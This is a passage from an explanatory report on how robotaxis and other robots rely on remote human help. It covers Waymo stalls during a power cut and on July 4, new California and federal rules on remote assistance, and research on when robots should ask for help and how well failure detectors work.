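These crews could not get through to Waymo quickly either. The company told a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026 that the surge had slowed answers on its hotline for emergency services, and SFCTA reports that one response took almost an hour. Officials said removing the cars was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo acknowledged it had relied too much on first responders. Smith writes that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the industry.

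Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. The training is useful, but it also prepares firefighters to look after a company's robots while trying to reach a fire. A firefighter will rightly put the fire first, so the car may wait even longer than it would have in the agents' queue.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and described changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. Its representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although Waymo had published the approximate numbers of operators and cars two weeks earlier.

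### The Fourth of July

The next large jam happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for a fireworks show. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterwards, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours, and Small reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three.

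Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others had run out of charge while idling and needed a tow. The company did not describe a backlog of requests this time, so the episode is weaker evidence than the power cut about whether it had enough agents. Agents can't recharge a car or clear a crowd, however quickly they answer. Tow crews can help, but they have to get through the same traffic, and cars that have idled in a jam for equally long tend to run out of charge at about the same time. A company therefore has to plan for surges in roadside work as well as in questions from cars.

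At least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks that night, and one of them caught fire. Waymo said nobody was hurt. If the cars classified the fireworks as harmless litter and so did not request help, more agents would not have helped.

The July problems were easier to plan for than the power cut because the date of the fireworks was known months ahead. Waymo told Markey that it sets staffing by city, time of day and forecasts of trips and mileage. Those forecasts can allow for a holiday, even if they don't include the streets that police will close, but they can't predict a substation fire.

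### Passengers who fall asleep

Some requests for help concern the passenger. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep while riding home late at night in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right.

A taxi driver can shake a silent passenger by the shoulder, but a remote agent may have only a camera and a loudspeaker, which makes it hard to tell deep sleep from a medical emergency. Most silent passengers late at night are presumably asleep, so most emergency calls about them will be false alarms. Calling is still understandable, because waiting could be fatal for the rare passenger who has collapsed. But each false alarm means that a fire crew again has to supervise the end of a robotaxi ride in addition to its usual work.

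Companies also differ in what their agents can find out about passengers. Waymo's agents do simple checks on who is in the car, and Tesla's staff can talk with a passenger who asks for help. Motional gives its vehicle agents no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin, which protects passengers' privacy but prevents agents from telling whether somebody is asleep. A louder wake-up routine at the end of the trip might prevent some fire brigade callouts without any agent having to look inside.

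### Rules on reporting and remote staff

No federal standard governs remote assistance, according to Markey's report. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that cover it, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants and require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The department may also limit a company's fleet size or operating area when public safety requires it.

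Automotive Fleet reports that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. This addresses one of San Francisco's complaints, but a prompt answer helps only if the person answering can get the car moved. The emergency-response provisions came into force on 1 July, three days before the fireworks, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The governor signed SB 1246, a California law on the same subject, and the secretary of state recorded it on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy (2026) notes that most such laws take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date. State senator Dave Cortese wrote the bill. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which his office issued before the signing, says the bill would require remote drivers to be based in the United States and hold a US licence. Cortese argued that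 emergency crews need a direct line to someone who can act, “not a corporate voicemail”.

The wording about drivers could matter a great deal to Waymo. An earlier version of the bill put the same requirements, including a California licence, on remote drivers and remote assistants. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised this because the two jobs are so different. By July the bill also covered local incident technicians, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). If the final licence rule applies only to remote drivers, as Cortese's summary suggests, Waymo could argue that the rule does not affect the agents in the Philippines, who Waymo says never drive.

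Senator Edward Markey introduced the *AV Safety Data Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 29 January, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require companies to send monthly reports on collisions and “unplanned stoppage” events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, according to PolicyRisk's *AV Safety Data Act*, which lists the bill as introduced. When his office published its report on 31 March (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Markey said he would soon introduce another bill, on the location, delay, qualifications and reporting of remote operators. It isn't clear whether he has.

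Reports of stoppages would show when help failed or came too late, but not how many requests agents answered in time. All seven companies withheld that figure from Markey. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether a fleet with few stoppages rarely needs human help or employs enough agents to handle an ordinary day.

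## Robots that decide when to ask for help

Nobody watches a robotaxi continuously, so its software has to detect when the car needs help. Any robot whose supervisor is busy with a patient or a harvest has to do the same. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with a simple rule that raised an alert when an exploring robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. Such a rule can detect a stuck robot, but not one driving steadily to the wrong room.

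Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how likely a robot is to make a mistake, so that it can ask for help before acting. Two methods, from 2021 and 2023, shaped this work. Both are dated, since they predate the current robots that run on large vision-language-action models, but newer methods still use their ideas.

### Scoring the possible next steps

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, receives a written description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for anything not on the list. The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is used as its confidence in that step. The system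 uses letters instead of full sentences because a model tends to give long sentences a lower probability than short ones, whatever they mean.

Language models can be very confident and wrong, so their raw confidence isn't a safe guide to when the robot should ask for help. Ren and colleagues calibrate it with conformal prediction. They collect example situations, and a person marks the right step in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right step, so a high score means the model had little confidence in that step.

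With N examples and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

For 99 examples and a tolerated error of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every step in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the confidences are 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, two steps remain and the robot asks which one to take. If they are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, only one remains and the robot takes it without asking. The robot also asks if no step reaches 0.3.

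If a new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest. If it is, the right step has a confidence of at least 0.3 and stays on the list. The 90 percent chance holds even if the model is inaccurate.

The robot should choose correctly in at least 90 percent of new situations, only if those situations resemble the ones used to calibrate it. A hospital that calibrates a robot in one building and moves it to another loses this guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step.

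The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. With 99 examples, about 6 percent of sets would give a true rate below 85 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the target would hold for 99 percent of sets. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

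### How often the calibrated robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. One worked in an office kitchen, and another sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given.

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, calibrated | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
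| Sorting, calibrated | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of runs |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Results were clearly better when the robots asked for help. In the kitchen, a robot that used the model's uncalibrated confidences needed help with 81 percent of tasks to do about as well as the calibrated robot, which asked less often. The calibrated robot fell short of its target for completed tasks because it sometimes chose the right plan but failed to carry it out, and the guarantee covers only the plan.

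A robot that asks for help with two tasks in three, though, frees little of a supervisor's attention for another job. The researchers made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer orders would presumably ask less. A weaker model can also make a robot ask more. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour the letters D and E, the kitchen planner still met its target but needed help with 86 percent of tasks. A buyer told only that a robot meets its 85 percent target can't tell how much of that success depended on a person answering its questions.

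### Requests within a budget

A supervisor might prefer to decide in advance how many interruptions are acceptable. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this. The robots learn a task by imitating a person's demonstrations and hand control to the person when a situation is novel or risky.

To estimate novelty, the researchers train five neural networks on different samples of the demonstrations. When the networks output very different movements, the robot is probably in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover. To estimate risk, the researchers use another network to predict the chance of completing the task from the current position, then subtract that chance from 1. They measure risk separately because a familiar step, such as lowering a ring over a peg that barely fits, can still be difficult.

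The person sets a budget, such as requests in 1 percent of time steps. The software then sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each at the level that only 1 percent of earlier situations exceeded. Since either can trigger a request, the total can reach about twice the budget. In a simulated test, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 percent of time steps and risk in 0.79 percent.

The budget limits how often the robot asks, but not how long each intervention lasts. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

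burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of switches to human control, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions the person takes per intervention. While learning the ring task, robots using an older method called SafeDAgger asked 3.89 times per successful run and needed 19.8 human actions. With ThriftyDAgger they asked only 0.88 times but needed 43.6 human actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each switch costs the person at least as much time as about eight actions. That is surely true of a nurse who has to leave a patient, but perhaps not of someone already sitting at the controls.

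### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues also tested people who had a second task. Ten participants aged 18 to 37 supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings onto pegs. Meanwhile, they played Concentration, a game of turning over cards to find matching pairs. When a chime sounded, they had to leave the game at once and steer the robot by keyboard until it no longer needed help. Robots that asked for help at the same time waited in a queue.

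Each participant tried ThriftyDAgger, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger that makes interventions longer and less frequent. In a fourth condition, they had no card game to play and instead watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Card pairs found | Tasks the robots completed | Share of time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
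| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 33.0 | 9.2 | 58% |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 68% |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 73% |
| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | – | 5.1 | 67% |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 58 percent more pairs in the game than with LazyDAgger, and the robots completed 80 percent more tasks. The robots also did better than when people gave them their full attention, probably because keeping track of three robots at once was hard. SafeDAgger, which interrupted people about every 28 seconds, frustrated them because they made no progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

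These results are encouraging for supervisors who can't watch, but the card game was not the participants' primary task. Even with the best method, they were interrupted about every 79 seconds and spent over half their time steering. The experimenters had told them to respond immediately, and once a robot was under human control, the simulation paused until the person pressed a key, so a slow response had little effect on the robots' performance. In a hospital, by contrast, the robot would stay in the corridor while the nurse finished what she was doing.

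### Detecting failure without a list of options

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models don't normally produce a short list of next steps for a person to choose from. According to *SAFE* (2025), they complete 80 to 90 percent of the tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 percent of new ones. Much recent research is therefore about detecting when a robot is failing or about to fail.

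A robot could still use its model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called Ask Before You Act, which requests corrections when the model is unsure of the tokens, or small units of output, that encode its movements. But Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these models' confidence did not match how often they succeeded. They propose two fixes, one of which averages the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction.

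*SAFE* also gives reason to doubt measures based on tokens. Its tests score a detector by how often it rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On new tasks in simulation, four measures of token uncertainty averaged only 54 to 62 percent. The detector that *SAFE* proposes is a small neural network that learns from past runs which patterns in the model's internal activations go with failure. It averaged 77 or 78 percent on new tasks, depending on the version.

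*SAFE* also sets its threshold with conformal prediction, but uses it to limit how often the alarm goes off during a successful run, for example to 5 percent, whereas Ren and colleagues limited how often the robot would choose wrongly. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble those used for calibration, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches.

Training this detector requires recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for them by raising an alarm when the model's internal activations differ from those on its training data, or when successive plans contradict each other. The robot plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the overlapping parts of two plans should agree, and in successful runs they mostly do.

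Seligmann and colleagues tested two models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. They measured precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, which is the share of failures detected. A score of 1 would mean perfect precision at every level of recall. The combined detector's scores ranged from 0.63 for one model on a task with cups to 1.00 for the other on a kitchen task. With scores this varied, a buyer would need results for the particular robot and job. Precision also depends on how often the robot fails, so comparing scores between tasks can mislead.

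Detectors that do well in one test may do much worse in another. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three models 500 times each in simulation and compared a new detector with earlier ones. The table shows how well two of these detectors separated failed runs from successful ones on new tasks. A score of 50 percent is again equivalent to guessing.

| Robot model | Runs that succeeded | *SAFE* detector | *FailureSpot* detector |
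|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.4% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| π0-FAST | 61.4% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA | 53.8% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

With OpenVLA, both detectors performed close to chance, although *SAFE* had reported 73 percent for the same detector and model. *SAFE* trained its detector on seven tasks and tested it on three new ones, while Ma and colleagues trained it on three and tested it on seven. The second test is more like the situation of a hospital or farm that keeps giving its robot new work.

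### Warning time

A supervisor who has to walk down a corridor needs an alarm that is both early and correct. Ma and colleagues went through the recordings frame by frame and marked when each robot first clearly went off course. Earlier detectors had learned from labels that marked the whole of a failed run as a failure, including the part in which the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues show one example in which the *SAFE* detector's alarm came too early and another in which it came too late.

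At its most accurate setting, the *FailureSpot* detector raised alarms, on average, before the robots went off course. This is promising, but a few very early alarms could offset many late ones in the average. The average is also given as a fraction of the length of a run, so a supervisor can't tell from it how many seconds of warning she would have. Some of the robots recovered on their own and finished the task, so even a correct alarm can lead somebody to make an unnecessary trip.

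*PREFAIL* (2026) measures usefulness more directly. It works out the last moment at which an intervention could still prevent a failure, and counts any later alarm as false, even though the robot does fail. Its ideal alarm comes at exactly that moment, so that the robot gets as much done as possible before it is interrupted. This makes sense when the robot corrects itself automatically. An alarm for a human supervisor would have to come earlier, perhaps by many minutes on a busy ward, because a person needs time to notice and respond.

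### The price of false alarms

Raising alarms earlier usually means more false alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold so that 5 percent of the successful runs used for fitting trigger an alarm, and requires three suspicious frames in a row before raising one. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what happens after the alarm.

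*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms are tolerable when a robot stops and restarts after every alarm. In its cost model, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would be worth using only with a false-alarm rate of at most 2.78 to 3.32 percent. Above that, the losses from restarts would exceed the detector's savings.

A small example shows why the limit on false alarms is so low. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of every 100 runs, each early alarm saves 30 seconds, and each needless restart wastes 60 seconds. The detector saves 5 × 30 = 150 seconds per 100 runs, but just three false alarms waste 180. If each false alarm also takes a nurse away from her work for a few minutes, the limit is much lower still.

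As with the gunners' cues, a smaller share of alarms is real when problems are rare. If a detector catches 80 percent of failures and raises an alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, about 94 percent of its alarms are real when the robot fails half the time, but only about 14 percent when it fails once in a hundred runs. The robots that Ma and colleagues tested failed in 19 to 46 percent of runs, so alarms would be less trustworthy on a robot reliable enough to sell than results like theirs suggest.

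People start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, as some of the student gunners did. If they ignore a robot's requests for help, the effect is the same as if the robot had stopped sending them. A budget like the one in ThriftyDAgger limits the number of interruptions, but it can't ensure that they are worth answering, and a strict budget may suppress an important request.

### Confident mistakes

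A robot that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask for help. Calibration limits how often this happens overall, but the mistakes can still be concentrated in the tasks the robot does without asking. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, the robot asked for help on about 67 of every 100 tasks and handled 33 alone. A target of 85 percent allows 15 wrong choices, and all 15 could be among those 33, so the robot could meet its target while getting almost half of its unsupervised tasks wrong. Ren and colleagues don't report that this happened, but a supervisor can't assume that each task the robot does without asking has an 85 percent chance of being right.

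The newer detectors have a similar weakness. Seligmann and colleagues write that theirs can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores part of its instructions, because its movements look normal. Such failures may be common. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the robot chose the wrong target in 24 percent of the failures analysed and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in 19 percent. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a second model that uses the camera images to check whether the robot is following its instructions. They also state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that people should not rely on it alone where a failure could hurt someone.

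Confident mistakes are harder to rule out in new surroundings, because calibration depends on the surroundings being similar to those in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered versions of a scene. This can help with the kinds of change the developers anticipated, but a farmer will eventually send the robot into a field that differs in ways they did not anticipate.

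### The helper who is assumed to be there

Most of these methods also depend on a person who answers promptly and correctly. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the person to help faithfully. *SAFE* assumes that somebody aborts the task or takes over after an alarm. These assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory, where the helper has nothing else to do.

Wrong answers can cause many failures because the robot asks so often. If a distracted nurse picked the wrong option for one question in ten, a robot that asked for help on 67 percent of its tasks could get up to 6.7 more tasks in every hundred wrong. With a target success rate of 85 percent, only about 78 percent would then be guaranteed. Late answers don't change this calculation, which doesn't include time, but they keep the robot waiting and, in a fleet, lengthen the queue.

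If a robot can't physically do any of the things it proposes, asking the supervisor to choose between them wastes her time, even if she answers promptly and correctly. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore uses conformal prediction to decide whether the robot should act, ask the user what they meant, or request retraining because it lacks the skill. Detecting failures early doesn't always help either. *Body and Soul* cites a 2026 study by Soddy and others that predicted a robot's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success.

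Jiang and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. Their robot explores tunnels, and a remote operator can help by marking points on a map for it to drive to. The software learned when help was useful from 134 recorded missions, some with simulated operators. During training, it earned 6 to 11 points for a request followed by useful help, depending on how much new ground the robot then covered, and lost a point if the help led to no progress. In a study with real users, the method improved exploration, reduced unnecessary alerts, and supported novices without holding experts back.

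However, the way the method scores unanswered requests makes it poorly suited to a busy supervisor. If nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, the robot still earns a point because it did need help. This is a sensible way to teach a robot to recognise its own difficulties, but it does little to discourage the robot from asking somebody who is too busy to answer. The operators in the study also had no other job to attend to.

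Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget over the day, allowing fewer requests at night, when fewer operators are available. A hospital could easily set such a schedule. But the robot's need for help doesn't fall at night, so with a smaller budget it must either take more risks alone or stop and wait. A schedule also doesn't adjust when the one nurse on duty is suddenly called to an emergency.

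## What research would need to establish

A hospital that allows its robots fewer requests at night is guessing how many interruptions its staff can handle. To set the limit properly, it would need to know how nurses divide their attention on a real shift. Most available measurements come from laboratories, where the experimenters usually chose the second task, if there was one, and no patient or harvest depended on it.

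### What expert groups have asked for since 2002

In the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a committee advising the US Army gave top priority to perception, because robot vehicles could not yet detect obstacles reliably. It also wanted research on how people and robots interact. Most controls were demanding to use, and no human-factors specialist had validated them. The committee wanted vehicles to monitor their own condition and report it to someone who could diagnose faults, but found that nobody was working on this. Without progress, it expected each vehicle to need at least four people to operate and maintain it, and it thought a ratio close to one person per vehicle was unlikely before 2025. The Army was far more optimistic when it later planned to give a tank platoon a robot without adding anyone to run it.

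The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a November 2004 workshop that came closer to the problem of a second job. The psychologist Christopher Wickens warned that people make mistakes when they stay too long on one task or when something striking but less important draws them away. He suggested easily recognised alerts for neglected tasks. John Pye, whose firm had tested a portable robot controller in Afghanistan for a month, reported that each robot required at least two soldiers on foot, one to operate it and one to watch their surroundings.

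Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) drew on three workshops with researchers, companies and US government agencies for *Assured Autonomy*. They asked which tests could show where a system works safely, and when a software update requires operators to be retrained. They also found a lack of testbeds and methods for measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together in realistically complex settings.

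Regulators want similar evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and assurance bodies said about inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. Participants wanted proof that operators can intervene effectively, and safety mechanisms that allow for the absence of human oversight. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether people in the nuclear industry can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring.

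All five documents call in some form for testing people and machines together, and for machines that make their condition or reasoning clear to the person in charge. Those from 2005 onwards also raise the issues of training and whether people can take over effectively. The documents aren't independent of one another, however. Missy Cummings chaired a session at the 2004 workshop and helped to organise the workshops behind the 2020 report, and the 2025 report takes its definition of assured autonomy from the 2020 one. The requests are also broad. An engineer who reads that operators must be able to intervene still doesn't know how quickly or reliably they must do so, or what other work they will be doing at the time.

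### How much attention supervisors give in real work

The experiments on gunners, drones and cars did not measure how often a nurse or a farmer looks at a robot during an ordinary working day. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) offers part of a method for doing so. Its software tracks a person's gaze while they watch two robots, each shown from three cameras. It then replays some of the moments when the person switched views, and the person explains why they left the old view and chose the new one. A language model groups the explanations into habits, which the person can correct.

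Twelve novices each tried the software with eight minutes of recorded video. Zhou and colleagues measured what drew their gaze from one robot to the other by dividing each activity's share of these gaze shifts by its share of the time. If a robot stands idle for 40 percent of the time but attracts only 20 percent of the shifts, idling scores 0.5. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and idling scored below 1. One participant grew bored when a robot got stuck and became interested again when it seemed to have found something. A stuck robot often looks idle, so supervisors may look less at a robot that needs their help.

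Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues agreed only modestly about which actions drew their attention, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was higher, from 0.54 to 0.70, within each group of four who watched the same kind of scene, so what draws attention seems to depend a good deal on what the robots are doing. But each person saw a different pair of clips and had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. Their explanations are also uncertain, since one participant couldn't tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them “fake remember”. The study did not test whether a display based on these habits improves supervision, and its participants had no other job to do.

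A field study could follow thirty nurses for two ordinary weeks, recording each look at the robot or its screen and what the nurse was doing in between. The useful measure is the whole set of gaps between looks. If the gaps are g₁, g₂ and so on, looks are brief, and one look is enough to notice a fault, then the share of randomly timed faults that go unnoticed for longer than an acceptable time w is

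share noticed too late = Σ max(gᵢ − w, 0) / Σ gᵢ

Suppose a nurse goes 5 minutes between checks on the robots nine times and 55 minutes once, and a fault can wait 10 minutes. If faults are equally likely at any time, she would notice 45 percent of them too late, even though her average gap is 10 minutes. These are the faults that occur in the first 45 minutes of the long gap.

Nurses might look at the robot more often than usual if they thought their employer would see the recordings. Zhou and colleagues' participants had similar privacy concerns, and the researchers recommend limits on who can see gaze data and how long it is kept. A hospital study would need such limits to get accurate measurements and to be fair to staff.

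### How long people need to regain awareness

Takeover studies measure only the time until a driver's first action. Even that measurement is missing for a nurse who turns from a patient to a robot. Rough figures presented at the National Research Council workshop come from field trials of experimental Army vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves about 88 percent of the time and needed human interventions of 1 to 3 minutes. If a typical intervention took 2 minutes, there was one about every 17 minutes. These figures include the time people spent working out what had happened, but don't report it separately.

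Researchers could use a mock ward with working nurses to measure how long it takes to understand a robot's situation after turning from another task. The robot would develop a fault at an unpredictable moment while a nurse was doing something simple, such as restocking a cupboard, or something absorbing, such as calculating a dose. The researchers would blank the robot's screen 5, 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds after she turned to it, then ask where the robot was, what had gone wrong and what it would do next. These questions correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

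A comparison group would watch the robot throughout, to show how many correct answers to expect from someone fully informed. The main measure would be how long nurses take to come within, say, 10 percentage points of that group's score. In separate runs without blanking the screen, the researchers would record when the nurse first noticed the alert, when she left her other task, and when she first did something that helped. These runs would have to be separate because blanking the screen would interrupt her response.

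The other task must have real priority. In the card-game study of robots threading rings, the experimenters told participants to drop everything when a robot called. Giving nurses the same instruction would remove the part of the delay that matters most on a ward, because a nurse may sensibly spend four minutes finishing with a patient before responding. The study should record that time separately from the time she spends confused.

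### What a robot should report, and when

People who watch a robot closely may step in too soon. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or artificial intelligence, and five were experienced. Each participant could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The recording then ended, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

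Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, but their help made no significant difference to how much of the tunnels the robot explored. People in the other groups gave the robot more time to free itself, and when they stepped in, it explored more than it would have alone. But in one tunnel, the robot did better without help from any group. It met no serious trouble there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

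These differences are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The experienced group was very small, and the tests of timing apparently treated the 108 interventions as independent although each person made four, which can exaggerate differences between groups. Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2, though only 19 people answered.

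Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study wanted the robot to ask for help, and novices wanted this most. Asking for help makes sense with a busy supervisor too, but these participants had nothing to do except watch. A nurse who is busy elsewhere is unlikely to step in too early. She needs to know whether the problem can wait, and whether the robot needs physical help or only an answer.

A hospital could test this by changing what its robots report from week to week, in random order. In some weeks, the robots would send a plain alert when stuck. In others, they would add how long the problem could safely wait and what kind of help they needed. In a third set of weeks, they would send these detailed alerts plus a short message every half hour that all was well. Researchers would measure how long robots stood idle, how often staff failed to respond in time, and how many minutes of patient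 care the messages interrupted. They would need all three measures because idle time alone would favour the scheme that disturbed nurses most.

The hospital should also record false alerts. Wickens told the 2004 workshop that automation makes performance worse if its reliability is below about 70 to 80 percent. It isn't obvious how to apply this figure here, because even an accurate detector can send mostly false alerts when the robot rarely fails.

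### How habits and skills change over months

The experiments on supervision lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, but a supervisor's habits may take months to form, as the robot works day after day and she checks it less. Her ability to fix it may fade over the same period. Bye also raises the possibility that a generation who have only ever monitored or reviewed may not be able to step in, or even to review well.

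A study of this would follow new supervisors for a year from their first day with a robot. Each month, researchers would use a week of records to measure how long each supervisor went between looks at the robot, then ask the supervisor to deal with an unfamiliar fault on a spare one. The records would show whether supervisors had stopped checking, and the test would show whether they had forgotten what to do. Half the supervisors, chosen at random, would also run the robot by hand for an hour each month, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. If their test results held up while their checking declined like everyone else's, the practice would have preserved their skill without keeping them checking.

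The robot will also change during the year. A new version may stop in different places or fail in new ways, so a supervisor's knowledge can go out of date even if she remembers everything she learned. Installing an update on half the wards a month before the rest would show whether supervisors miss more faults after a change. This would also help answer Topcu and colleagues' question about when operators need retraining.

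Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea for keeping operators active. A language model could give them good and bad advice in random order, so that they would have to think about all of it. But an operator who followed the bad advice could do damage unless something else blocked the action, and one who had caught many deliberate errors might start to reject good advice. Researchers should therefore test the idea in a simulator.

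### What training helps

One earlier experiment suggests how long even a simple task takes to learn. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) had 20 people take a simulated robot along the only path through a search-and-rescue course to a victim and back. The robot could drive itself to a point on a map, or the person could steer it with a joystick. Ten people decided for themselves when to switch, and for the other ten, the software could also switch. Once per run, participants also spent 30 seconds judging whether pairs of rotated objects were identical. The experimenters told them to prioritize this task over the robot, which makes the study unusually relevant to supervisors with another job.

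Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. They then did the same mission five times.

| Who could switch control | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person only | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| The person or the software | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

After five runs, people had closed only 50 to 60 percent of the gap between their first-run time and the expert's. The expert's times are a rough benchmark because he was one of the experimenters and did only one run in each condition. Still, the results suggest that people who pass a training test may be far from their best. Chiou and colleagues also mention an earlier study whose experimenters considered 20 minutes of training insufficient but realistic, because an operator would train once and then rarely use the robot. Many nurses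 and farmhands will also train once and rarely use their robots.

On the object task, people whose software could switch control got 6.6 answers right without the robot beforehand and 8.5 in the fifth run, while the other group hardly changed. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to rely on the software. Practice at the task may also have helped, since the test without the robot always came first. Participants also knew the interruption was coming, though not exactly when, and it took up only about a tenth of the mission. A nurse's patients would take up a much larger share of her time.

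Hospitals need to know how much of their training people remember when a fault occurs. Researchers could randomly assign ninety nurses to a 20-minute demonstration, practice until they reached a set standard, or the same practice plus a ten-minute refresher every month. After one, three and six months, each nurse would face faults she had not practised, without warning and while caring for a simulated patient. Researchers would measure the share of faults she fixed within the time available. If the first two groups did equally badly after six months, the hospital could spend the money for long initial training on refreshers or a better robot instead.

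### Why rare failures are hard to study

To show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 1 percent of the faults that need them, an employer would have to observe about 300 faults without a single miss. If supervisors missed 1 percent and each fault were independent, the chance of no misses in n faults would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. At one fault per 100 hours of supervision, observing 300 faults would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

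| Claim to support | Faults needed without a miss | Hours at one fault per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors miss fewer than half | 5 | 500 |
| Fewer than 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

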